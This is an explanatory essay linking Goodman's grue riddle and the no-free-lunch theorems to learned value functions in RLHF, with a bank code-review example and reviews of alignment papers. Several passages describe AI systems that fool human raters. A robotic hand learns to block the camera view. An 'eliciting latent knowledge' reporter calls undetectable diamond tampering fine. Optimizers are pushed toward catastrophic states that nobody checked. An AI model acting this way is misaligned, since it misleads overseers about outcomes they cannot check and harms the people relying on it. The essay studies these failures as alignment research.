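# Why Agreement on Checked Value Judgments Does Not Fix a Learned Value Function: Goodman's Riddle, No Free Lunch and Inductive Bias

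## Checked cases, uncheckable cases and Goodman's riddle

Developers usually cannot write down a complete rule for what counts as good behavior in an AI system. Instead, they collect human judgments on particular outputs and train a network to reproduce those judgments and extend them to outputs that nobody has judged. The network learns a value function, which is a rule that assigns every case a verdict or a score for how good it is. People can compare this rule with their own verdicts on the cases they have examined. How much a good match on those cases reveals about the rest is a version of an older question about induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave that question its best-known modern form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

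### Learning values from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people give feedback on the outputs of a model already trained to produce text. Next, a second network, the reward model, learns to imitate this feedback. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then adjusts the first model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude both went through some version of this procedure.

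In the feedback step, raters most often see two outputs and pick the better one. Choosing takes less effort than assigning numbers, which different raters do inconsistently, but it doesn't show how strongly a rater prefers the chosen output. Labels no longer come only from hired raters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists experts, other AI systems and automatic task verifiers as sources.

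The reward model gives a score r(x, y) to each output y for a prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers generally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the notation of *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the probability that a rater prefers y to a second output y′ is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

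Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A two-point lead raises an output's chance to about 88 percent, and a four-point lead raises it to about 98 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The system then trains to raise its score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting model.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every output for a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons can identify rewards only relative to one another. So even in this simple setting, infinitely many functions fit the same data. This ambiguity is harmless because all of these functions rank the outputs for a prompt in the same order. The problem is functions that fit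 the data but rank outputs differently for prompts that no rater has seen.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based their approach on two assumptions. They assumed that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, and that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behavior that leads to it. For example, someone who could never beat a professional at Go can still find out who won a game. But Leike and colleagues also wanted to eventually extend the approach to domains too complex for people to evaluate directly, where an unaided rater cannot judge outcomes reliably.

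### All cases, checkable cases and checked cases

A case is anything that a value function has to score, such as an answer, a plan, a pair of programs or a state of the world. Only some cases are checkable, meaning that people could verify the correct verdict. Checked cases are the checkable cases whose correct verdict people have already verified and used in training or testing.

Software gives an example of each kind of case. In a checked case, a rater runs two short programs that sort a list of names, sees that one loses the last entry, and marks the other as better. Two equally short programs that sort dates, which nobody has run yet, are a checkable case that is still unchecked. An uncheckable case is a pair of versions of a bank's payment system, each millions of lines long, one of which contains a security hole so obscure that no available reviewer would find it. One version is better,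 but no available human rater can tell which.

A checkable case can serve as a test even if no one has checked it yet. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 checkable pairs at random, has raters verify them, and finds that the reward model picks the better program in 970. This is good statistical evidence that the model errs on roughly 3 percent of the pairs that the same procedure would draw. It provides no such evidence about payment systems, because no pair of that kind could have entered the sample. A larger sample would make the estimate for checkable pairs more precise, but it would still provide no such evidence about the others. Casper and colleagues point to a related weakness in a common indirect test, in which developers train a system against the reward model and then ask people to rate the results. Because human approval is the signal in both training and evaluation, whatever misleads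 raters during training is likely to mislead them during evaluation too.

Which cases can be checked depends on who the raters are and what tools they have. Leike and colleagues proposed extending the range of checkable cases by letting agents from an earlier round of training help the user evaluate the next ones. How many cases people can check without such help is uncertain, but it may be fewer than one would expect. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Other readers might have found the errors these people missed, so the result does not show that the summaries were uncheckable in the strict sense.

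### Goodman's riddle

David Hume first set out the problem of induction in 1739. In a shorter version from 1748, he asked what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. In Henderson's reconstruction in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume argues that logic alone cannot justify this expectation, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Hume also argues that experience cannot justify it, because any appeal to experience already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

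Goodman thought that this demand for a justification was misplaced. People justify rules of inference, including the rules of deductive logic, by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences they accept, and in his view nobody can do more than that. The task that remains is to state the rules of good inductive inference. A natural first attempt is the rule that a generalization gains support from its instances: each green emerald supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that this rule fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives the definition as follows, where t is some future time:

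x is grue if and only if x is examined before t and green, or x is not examined before t and blue.

An emerald can be grue without ever changing color. A green emerald that a jeweler examines before t is grue, and so is a blue emerald that stays in the ground until after t.

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, sets out two arguments. The first has a thousand premises, from "Emerald 1 is green" to "Emerald 1000 is green", and concludes that all emeralds are green. The second replaces "green" with "grue" in every line and concludes that all emeralds are grue. The two words apply to exactly the same stones among those examined before t, which include all thousand emeralds, so the premises of the second argument are true whenever those of the first are. If instances support a generalization, the thousand emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" just as strongly as "all emeralds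 are green". Yet the two conclusions conflict over the first emerald examined after t, which will be green if the first conclusion is true and blue if the second is. One can also define a similar word with red or yellow in place of blue and obtain equal support for those colors.

Hume's doubt applies to all predictions alike, but Goodman's problem remains even if we set that doubt aside. Even if nature is uniform and unexamined emeralds will resemble the examined ones, they might resemble them in being green or in being grue, and the assumption of uniformity favors neither. We also need an account of which predicates are projectible, meaning that we can properly carry them over from observed cases to unobserved ones. The form of an inference does not determine whether its predicate is projectible. One piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, while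 one man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are, although both inferences generalize from a single instance. Goodman's own answer relied on entrenchment, the record of past predictions in which people have used a word.

### The value generalization problem

Values face the same difficulty, which Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem. He writes V(o) for the value a person places on an outcome o, meaning how the person would judge o on encountering it, and V′ for an AI system's representation of V. The person can communicate their values for only some outcomes, a set S. Even if V′ agrees with V on all of S, that agreement does not determine the value V′ assigns to any outcome outside S. His example is that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom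 but has never had the chance to show it by, say, running away from one. A system that learns from his behavior would have to predict this value from his other values.

The same reasoning applies if S stands for the checked cases, which are usually fewer than the values a person could communicate. The emeralds examined before t then correspond to the checked cases, "green" corresponds to V, and "grue" corresponds to a rival value function that agrees with V on every checked case but differs on at least one other.

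The emerald problem is easier in one respect, because after t someone can look at a newly dug emerald and find out which hypothesis was wrong. Raters can test a learned value function on checkable cases in the same way. But if a rival departs from V only on uncheckable cases, raters will never be able to recognize its verdicts as mistaken unless better tools or better raters make those cases checkable.

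A verdict can be correct even where nobody can tell what it is, because on de Font-Reaulx's definition, how a person would judge an outcome can be a fact even if the person has never thought about it. The definition needs some care, though, since a reviewer who saw the faulty version of the payment system would probably judge it sound. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar difficulty about a man who values smoking because he falsely believes it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether a system should serve what the man wants or what he would want if he knew better. For the software raters, the second reading is more plausible. The intended extension is the set of verdicts on further cases that the people who supplied the judgments meant the system to reach, and none of them meant it to prefer programs whose flaws are hard to find.

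How much the gap matters depends on what the system can affect. A music service that picks the next song has a narrow range of outcomes to get right, and de Font-Reaulx grants that Spotify predicts quite well what people will like, even from bands they have never heard. Spotify has data on many other listeners. Each prediction can also be checked, because the listener hears the song, though de Font-Reaulx does not make this point. A system that can cause unprecedented events has no earlier instances of them to generalize from, and errors about those events could do the most harm. De Font-Reaulx still thinks the problem can be solved, because people value many things as means to other things.

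### Why better ratings do not remove the problem

The unreliability of raters is a separate problem from value generalization, though the two are easy to confuse. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63 to 77 percent from three RLHF projects, some between raters and some between raters and researchers. Raters can also all err in the same direction. In one experiment, people who saw only flat images judged a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters could not tell this from reaching toward it.

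These faults have remedies. Repeated ratings of the same pair average out careless slips, and the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for them, since it gives only the probability of each choice. A second camera angle would probably have corrected the judgments about the robotic hand. But Goodman's riddle arises even when all thousand emeralds are described correctly.

Even if raters never slipped, saw everything relevant and agreed with one another, and a reward model reproduced every rating they gave, the record would contain the correct verdict on each case in S and no verdict on any other case. Casper and colleagues note that reward models can generalize badly even from correctly labeled data, because there can be many ways to fit the feedback, even in the limit of infinite data. They class this as a fundamental limitation, one that developers could fully overcome only with a method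 that is no longer RLHF, whereas they class careless mistakes as tractable. Even infinite data can leave out relevant cases. An endless supply of comparisons between short sorting programs, for example, would include no comparison between payment systems.

Some disagreement among raters reflects different values rather than error, and Casper and colleagues criticize current techniques for treating all disagreement as noise. When raters want different things, there is no single V for V′ to match. This difficulty is serious, but it is separate from the value generalization problem, which arises even for a single rater with perfectly consistent values.

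Any single choice can also be ambiguous. De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Background knowledge helps, since Ben has probably made a mistake if he is known to hate anchovies. The value generalization problem remains even after a system has interpreted every such choice correctly.

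A trained reward model will still return a score for the two payment systems if someone feeds them in. The ratings do not determine that score, so it must depend in part on something else, such as the design of the network, what the network learned before it was trained on the ratings, or the training procedure. In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well.

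## How a rival value function is built

One can build a rival by taking the intended value function, keeping its verdict on every checked case, and changing its verdict on at least one other case. The rival passes every test the developers have run, because those tests used only checked cases.

### Five decisions and four functions

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide which proposed changes to its payment software to adopt. The system's value function gives each proposal a yes or a no, and there are only five proposals. Spelling corrects a misspelled word in an error message. Refunds would let customers claim the same refund twice. Rounding fixes a fault that overcharges some customers by a cent. Encryption replaces the code that protects card numbers, and Routing replaces the code that sends payments to other banks.

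Reviewers have verified the verdicts on the three small changes: yes to Spelling, no to Refunds and yes to Rounding. Encryption and Routing each run to millions of lines, and no available reviewer can tell whether either is safe. Suppose Encryption contains a security hole and Routing is sound, so the intended verdicts are no to Encryption and yes to Routing. The table lists every function that agrees with the reviewers on the checked cases.

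| Decision | Status | Intended function | Approve-both rival | Reject-both rival | Reverse-both rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | checked | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Refunds | checked | no | no | no | no |
| Rounding | checked | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Encryption | uncheckable | no | yes | no | yes |
| Routing | uncheckable | yes | yes | no | no |

The reviewers have fixed three verdicts and left two open. Each open verdict can be yes or no, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possible functions, the intended one and three rivals. The reviewers' record is the same whichever of the four the system has learned.

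There are 2^n ways to assign a yes or a no to each of n cases. Each check fixes one verdict and halves the number of functions that still fit, so the bank's reviewers cut 32 functions to 16, then 8, then 4. When k cases remain unchecked, 2^k functions still fit, and all but one of them are rivals.

More checking therefore helps, but only up to a point. If 20 of 1,000 unchecked cases are uncheckable, reviewers who verify the other 980 cut the number of fitting functions from 2^1000 to 2^20, or 1,048,576. They cannot reduce it further with the same tools, but they could with a new one. If such a tool let the bank's reviewers find the hole in Encryption, two of the four functions would drop out, leaving the intended function and the reject-both rival. On any case that stays unchecked, half of the surviving functions give a yes and half give a no, and the no-free-lunch theorems concern averages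 over collections of this kind.

The count assumes that every combination of verdicts is possible, but reviewers sometimes know how two cases are related without knowing the verdict on either. If the bank's reviewers learned that exactly one of the two large programs was safe, they could discard the approve-both and reject-both rivals. This would leave the intended function and the reverse-both rival, which is wrong about both programs.

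Value functions that assign scores have infinitely many rivals. Any real-valued rival ranks outcomes transitively (if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C), so a search for circular preferences will not expose it.

### Rivals that follow a rule

Most of the rival functions in a large count are arbitrary. They match the intended function on the checked cases, then either depart from it on scattered cases with nothing in common or switch at a random point, for example by reversing the verdict on every large program submitted after a certain date. Someone could write such a function down, but the switch has no connection with what made the checked verdicts correct.

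Other rivals have a rationale because they follow a rule that explains the checked verdicts about as well as the intended rule does. The main one is "what a human rater would approve". It matches "what is good" wherever raters judge correctly, and the bank's reviewers judged correctly on Spelling, Refunds and Rounding.

The approval rule's verdicts on the uncheckable cases depend on the reviewers' habits. If reviewers pass any program in which they find no fault, they would pass both Encryption and Routing, so the approve-both rival is the approval rule in their bank. If they reject whatever they cannot verify, they would reject both, so the reject-both rival is the approval rule in their bank. Either way, the rule gives the right verdict on one of the two programs by luck. Only the reverse-both rival has no obvious rationale.

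The approval rule also has an advantage when raters make mistakes. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to AI alignment, describes a chatbot with a critic, a component that learns to predict how much reward a person will give a reply. The critic can read the internal computations of a model that represents both what is true and what the user believes. It could learn honesty by lowering its score whenever a reply differs from what the model represents as true, or it could lower its score whenever a reply differs from what the user believes. The essay judges the two rules about equally complex, but the second predicts reward better because people sometimes mark down true statements they think are false and reward false ones they fail to catch.

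Mistaken labels make the approval rule fit the data better than the intended rule, so it is not strictly a rival, which by definition fits equally well. If every label is correct, the two rules tie. According to the essay, current language models start from human writing instead of learning their values from scratch as this critic does, and that starting point probably explains much of their mostly good behavior.

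A different rival can arise because people value some things for what they lead to. A reviewer at the bank may prefer programs that pass many automatic tests, because such programs usually fail less often. A learner could take passing tests to be good in itself, and it would still give the right verdict wherever the programs that pass more tests are also the more reliable ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this confusion can be harmful. In its example, a person judges states by the future reward they lead to, and a standard reward-learning algorithm treats those judgments as descriptions of what is good in itself. The behavior that scores best under the learned reward then does very badly by the person's real standard. Even slightly mixing means and ends can cause severe misalignment in this example. The result concerns one constructed environment, so it does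 not show how often the confusion would be this harmful.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more precise form of the approval rival. Its example is a building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond from thieves. A trained predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people like.

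Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. But a model that accurately predicts this footage must somehow represent the tampering that produces it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

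Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers people know. In the simplest plan, a weak AI operates the vault, so people understand everything that happens and any tampering is obvious. Developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these checked cases will also answer correctly when a stronger system carries out plans that nobody can follow.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables connected by probabilities. They then describe two reporters:

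- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of these descriptions fits.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

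Both reporters give the same correct answer when people understand the scene. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. The two reporters have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as long as the training labels contain no errors. If people mislabel even one scene, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets the lower loss.

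A reporter answers questions of fact, but any value function that relies on its answers inherits its errors. A system that picks plans using the human simulator's answers gets as much credit for undetectable tampering as for guarding the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues then look for training data that would separate the two reporters. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the result. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer makes mistakes, because the camera software may have a hundred weaknesses and the operator may exploit one that the observer didn't think of. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who considers all hundred, avoids these mistakes and fails only on attacks that rely on facts no human knows. AI assistants could teach people some of those facts, but a reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that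 the training budget can produce. As with the bank, each new kind of check eliminates some rivals and leaves others.

People could also compare the reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter reports tampering only where a person could see it, something is probably wrong, even if nobody can verify the answer about the other scene. A human simulator might still give answers that pass every comparison people can make. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but they say their argument is far from conclusive.

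They looked for any possible world in which a training plan fails, so a successful counterexample shows that a bad reporter could result, but not how often one would. They also found the optimistic view plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and translating its understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer. They ended up unsure whether the problem has any fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones.

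### Goodman's date and the limit of human checking

Goodman's date t is arbitrary, since nothing happens to emeralds then. A learner who knew all about gems, mining and light would find no reason to expect stones first examined after t to differ from the rest.

The limit of human checking, by contrast, is a real feature of the world. It depends on how much code a reviewer can read in a day, which flaws experts have learned to look for, and what a camera cannot show. It also leaves traces in ordinary data, such as bug reports on programs that reviewers had passed. To predict well what people write and choose, a system has to represent some of this. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" that raters' systematic errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". If that is right, a learner can represent the approval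 rule by learning how people judge, instead of storing the intended rule plus a long list of exceptions.

A defense against grue may not work against the approval rival. For example, refusing to project any predicate that mentions a date would exclude grue but not "what a human rater would approve", which mentions no date. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues more generally that getting rid of the word "grue" alone does not solve the riddle.

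Developers can move the limit of checking because it depends on the raters. They can train a system on novices' judgments and then test it on cases that only experts can check. If the system has learned to predict what novices approve, it will make the novices' mistakes on those cases, and the experts will see them. Nobody can run a similar test for grue before t. However, a system that imitates experts would still pass this test.

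### What a divergence costs under optimization

Someone who checks cases at random will rarely find the error in a value function that is wrong about one case in a million. But a system that optimizes for the function searches for the outcome with the highest score, and if the function mistakenly gives a terrible outcome a high score, the search leads there.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, model this with a set of possible states of the world, a human value function f and an agent's value function g. The developers cannot guarantee that g equals f, but they can guarantee that g passes some test of similarity to f, and they deploy the agent if it does. An optimizer turns g and a level of optimizing power k into probabilities for the states. It must satisfy three main conditions: at k = 0, the starting probabilities do not change;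 as k grows, the expected value of g never falls; and as k grows without limit, all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum.

Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if, in that limit, the expected value of f falls to its minimum for every optimizer and every starting distribution. In their simplest model, there are finitely many states, both functions take values from 0 to 1, and g passes the test if it differs from f on at most a fraction β of the states. They prove that if people value some states more than others and consider no state perfect, a catastrophic g can differ from f on only one state, so it passes the test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

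The proof builds a rival value function by keeping the human value of every state except the worst one, which it gives a score of 1. In the example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People assign 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning one train or the other, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent's function has the same three positive values but assigns 1 to the crash.

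One of their optimizers, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If all four states start equally likely, this gives the following figures.

| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash when optimizing g | Expected human value when optimizing g | Expected human value when optimizing f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
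| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The error does little damage at low power but determines the outcome at high power, even though g is exactly right about the other three states. Any rater would recognize a train crash, so developers who checked all four states would catch the error. The example therefore applies to learned values only when developers can't check the state that g scores wrongly.

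The result is weaker when human values are easier to satisfy. If people consider some states perfect and f takes at least three values, a catastrophic g has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. With 100 perfect states among 1,000, g would have to be wrong about at least 101 states, so a test that allowed fewer than 101 errors would exclude it.

In a second model the states form a continuum, and the value functions f and g are both continuous and each reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The test limits how often f and g may differ by more than a small tolerance on sampled states. A catastrophic g can pass however strict the limits are, because it can rise to 1 around the worst state in a spike too thin for sampling to hit often. Testing the worst state directly would rule out a spike exactly there, but a spike right beside it could still pass. Cross and colleagues admit that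 this construction is unnatural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

Their third model produces rivals that are less artificial. Human value and the agent's value both rise with each of several attributes, but the agent may trade one attribute against another at a different rate than people do. For example, a restaurant agent's value function can increase with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet be highest where the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. An outcome is on the frontier if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the feasible outcomes are bounded, maximizing some function of this kind brings human value to a given level or below if and only if people assign that level or less to some outcome on the frontier.

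An agent that optimizes the approval rival ends up in the state that looks best to raters, which could be disappointing or terrible but is not necessarily the worst possible. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue against measuring misalignment by the worst possible value, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. They compare misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest, causing the animals to suffer, but far less than if they had set out to torture them. They propose measuring harm by how far an agent moves the world from what would have happened without it toward a state unrelated to human preferences. By this measure, an outcome can be catastrophic even when its value to humans is well above the minimum.

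*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, considers a score fitted to data such as human choices and an agent that knows its environment well enough to maximize that score. The researchers assume that nearly all possible outcomes are worth far less to people than the present state of the world. Under their conditions, almost any fixed score over outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behavior is safe in this model, because a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

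Cross and colleagues also favor limiting optimization, for example with quantilizers, which choose an action from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the top one. Their theorems show that catastrophic functions can pass the tests, but not how likely training is to produce such a function. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the functions a system might learn, which their model doesn't include.

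## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove about learned values

After the bank's reviewers have checked everything they can, four value functions still fit their record, and the learning algorithm has to choose one. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that even a well-designed algorithm can be expected to choose better than a coin toss only under some assumption about which functions are likely to be correct. If every possible function counts equally, all algorithms have the same average error rate on cases outside their training data. Computer scientists call this result and related ones the no-free-lunch theorems.

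### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert's subject is supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives some cases with their correct verdicts and has to give verdicts on others. In the simplest version, there are finitely many cases and only two verdicts, yes (1) and no (0). A function f gives the correct verdict on every case. From a training set, which contains some of the cases with their correct verdicts, the learner produces its own function h. Its off-training-set error is

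E = Σ p(x) · |h(x) − f(x)|,

where the sum covers the cases outside the training set and p(x) is the probability that an unseen case turns out to be x. A wrong verdict on x adds p(x) to the sum and a right one adds nothing, so E is the probability that h is wrong about an unseen case.

In *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, a note dating from 1999, Baxter (2019) states the theorem for yes/no verdicts. For every learner, the average of E over all possible functions f and all training sets of a given size is exactly 1/2. The theorem requires that the correct verdicts on unseen cases do not influence the contents of the training set.

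The bank's five proposals show why this is true. A majority learner gives every unseen proposal the verdict that was more common among the checked ones, and a minority learner gives it the other verdict. Two of the three checked proposals got a yes, so the majority learner approves both unseen proposals, Encryption and Routing, and the minority learner rejects both. The table gives the share of these two verdicts that each learner gets wrong.

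| If the correct function is the | Correct verdicts on Encryption and Routing | Majority learner's error | Minority learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function | no, yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Approve-both rival | yes, yes | 0 | 1 |
| Reject-both rival | no, no | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse-both rival | yes, no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Even a learner that rejects Encryption and approves Routing, as the bank would want, has the same average error. It makes no errors if the intended function is correct, two if the reverse-both rival is correct, and one in each of the other rows. Two of the four functions approve each unseen proposal and two reject it, so either verdict is wrong under two of them. The average error is 1/2 on each proposal separately, so it stays the same even if Encryption comes up more often than Routing.

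The theorem averages over all 32 functions, not just these four. The reviewers could have given eight different sets of verdicts on the three small proposals, and a learner may respond differently to each set. But four functions fit each set, and the same count gives an average of 1/2 within every group of four, so the average over all 32 is also 1/2. The same argument works for any number of cases.

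The theorems also apply to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. Cross-validation trains each algorithm on part of the data and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. Wolpert showed that, loosely speaking, each method has lower error than the other on cases outside the training set for equally many possible functions. He also showed that a low error rate on a large training set doesn't by itself make a low error rate on unseen cases probable, even for a learner of limited flexibility.

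The equality holds when one counts wrong verdicts, but reward models give scores. Wolpert (1995) pointed out that some algorithms do better than others under other measures of error, such as the squared difference between the predicted and correct scores. Suppose the correct score of an unseen case is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner that answers 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 1/2, while a learner that always answers 0.5 has an error of 1/4. The second learner does better only because it hedges, and it has learned nothing from the checked cases.

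Goodman's riddle shows that incompatible functions can fit the same evidence. Wolpert's theorem adds that a cleverer learning algorithm won't help unless some of these functions are more likely to be correct than others. His earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, draws the practical conclusion that anyone who uses a learning algorithm in the real world implicitly relies on an assumption about the physical universe.

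### What the uniform average assumes

Most of the functions in Wolpert's average have no pattern. With 1,000 unchecked proposals, nearly all of the 2^1000 functions that fit the checked judgments look like the results of 1,000 coin tosses. An orderly function, such as one that approves exactly the programs without security holes, gets no more weight than any one of the patternless ones.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) treats the uniform average as a worst-case assumption. It cites Rao and colleagues, who argued in 1995 that this average describes a random universe in which learning is impossible. If reviewers in such a universe had checked 999 spelling corrections and found them all acceptable, the next one would still have only a 50 percent chance of being acceptable.

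Developers can test this assumption on checkable cases. If coin tosses decided the correct verdicts, a reward model would have less than one chance in 10^240 of picking the better program in at least 970 of 1,000 new pairs. A developer who gets this result can therefore reject the uniform average as a description of such pairs. The test doesn't cover uncheckable cases, but it would be strange if good and bad programs stopped following any pattern just at the length where reviewers can no longer read them.

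Wolpert wrote that some algorithms work better in practice because the real world isn't uniform. But he argued that nobody can prove this without assumptions, and he thought that the users of an algorithm had to show that the real distribution of problems suited it. He also defended the uniform average as the typical case, since as many distributions favor one algorithm as favor another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument repeats the uniform assumption one level up, by giving equal weight to distributions instead of functions. They think Wolpert has to justify that assumption and hasn't. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability for each possible learning problem.

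This is a good reply to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it helps less with learned values. Suppose the intended function and the reverse-both rival each have a 50 percent chance of being correct. The two disagree about both Encryption and Routing, so every learner again has an average error of 1/2. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, Rao and colleagues had already shown that the theorem holds under nonuniform distributions that keep a certain symmetry.

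Suppose the reverse-both rival is replaced with the approve-both rival, which is the approval rule at a bank with lenient reviewers. Both functions approve Routing, so a learner can get that verdict right. They disagree on Encryption, where no learner can expect to do better than a coin toss. Giving more weight to orderly functions would eliminate most of the 2^1000 candidates in the larger example, but it would not by itself decide between these two, because both are orderly.

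Sterkenburg and Grünwald replace Wolpert's statement with a weaker one that needs no probabilities over functions. For every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it performs badly and another such algorithm performs well. In the bank example, if the reject-both rival is correct, the majority learner gets both large proposals wrong and the minority learner gets both right. Every algorithm of this kind therefore has an inductive bias, which suits some situations and not others.

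### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis class

Textbooks still contain proofs that some learning algorithms are better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how this is possible by distinguishing algorithms that take only data from model-dependent algorithms, which also need a hypothesis class (the set of functions they may choose from). The user supplies this class, and with it most of the bias. We can then compare the algorithm's performance with that of the best function in the class. Bayesian learning gives no answer until the user also supplies a prior probability for each hypothesis.

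Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the function in the class F that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose that F is finite, and that the n training cases and all later cases come independently from the same distribution. The expected error rate of the chosen function then exceeds that of the best function in F by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. With a million functions and 10,000 training cases, the difference is at most about 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the function with the most training errors ends up equally close to the worst function in F. So if the two algorithms use the same class, and the class contains functions of clearly different quality, there is good reason to prefer the first.

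Wolpert's theorem doesn't contradict this guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that under the uniform average, when there is enough data for the guarantee to be tight, the best and worst functions in F should both be wrong about half the time, so even the best would be little better than guessing.

For learned values, a guarantee of this kind doesn't determine whether the algorithm returns the intended function or the approval rule. If F contains both, they fit the checked verdicts equally well when those verdicts are all correct, and the algorithm may return either one. Both satisfy the guarantee, because it covers only errors on the kind of case that raters can check. Cross-validation can't distinguish them, since the cases it holds back for testing are checked cases too.

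A developer could avoid the problem by choosing a class that contains the intended function but not the approval rule. This is hard with neural networks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that large networks can represent practically any continuous function, so the class excludes almost nothing, and the effective bias comes from how the training procedure interacts with the network. They also concede that a guarantee relative to a class doesn't justify the class. Trying to justify it soon leads back to the original problem of induction.

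### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

The guarantee for empirical risk minimization assumes that later cases come from the distribution that supplied the training data, which uncheckable cases cannot do.

Baxter thought that a similar feature made Wolpert's theorem irrelevant to machine learning. He showed that, for a fixed distribution of test cases, the theorem applies only if no test case could ever have appeared in training. He compared this to training a network to recognize faces by showing it handwritten characters, which nobody would do. But a similar situation is normal for uncheckable cases. For example, a developer might train a reward model on short programs and then rely on its scores for payment systems.

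Baxter also held that the theorem's negative conclusion doesn't extend to very large sets of cases if training and testing cases can overlap, however rarely. Baxter is right about the theorem's conditions, but the overlap makes little practical difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider cases that consist of 40 yes/no features, with all combinations equally likely. With fewer than a million training cases, the expected error on all cases differs from the expected error on unseen cases by less than about one in a million. If the average error on unseen cases were 1/2, the average error on all cases would be almost exactly 1/2 too. Ordinary learning must therefore succeed because of regularities that connect different cases.

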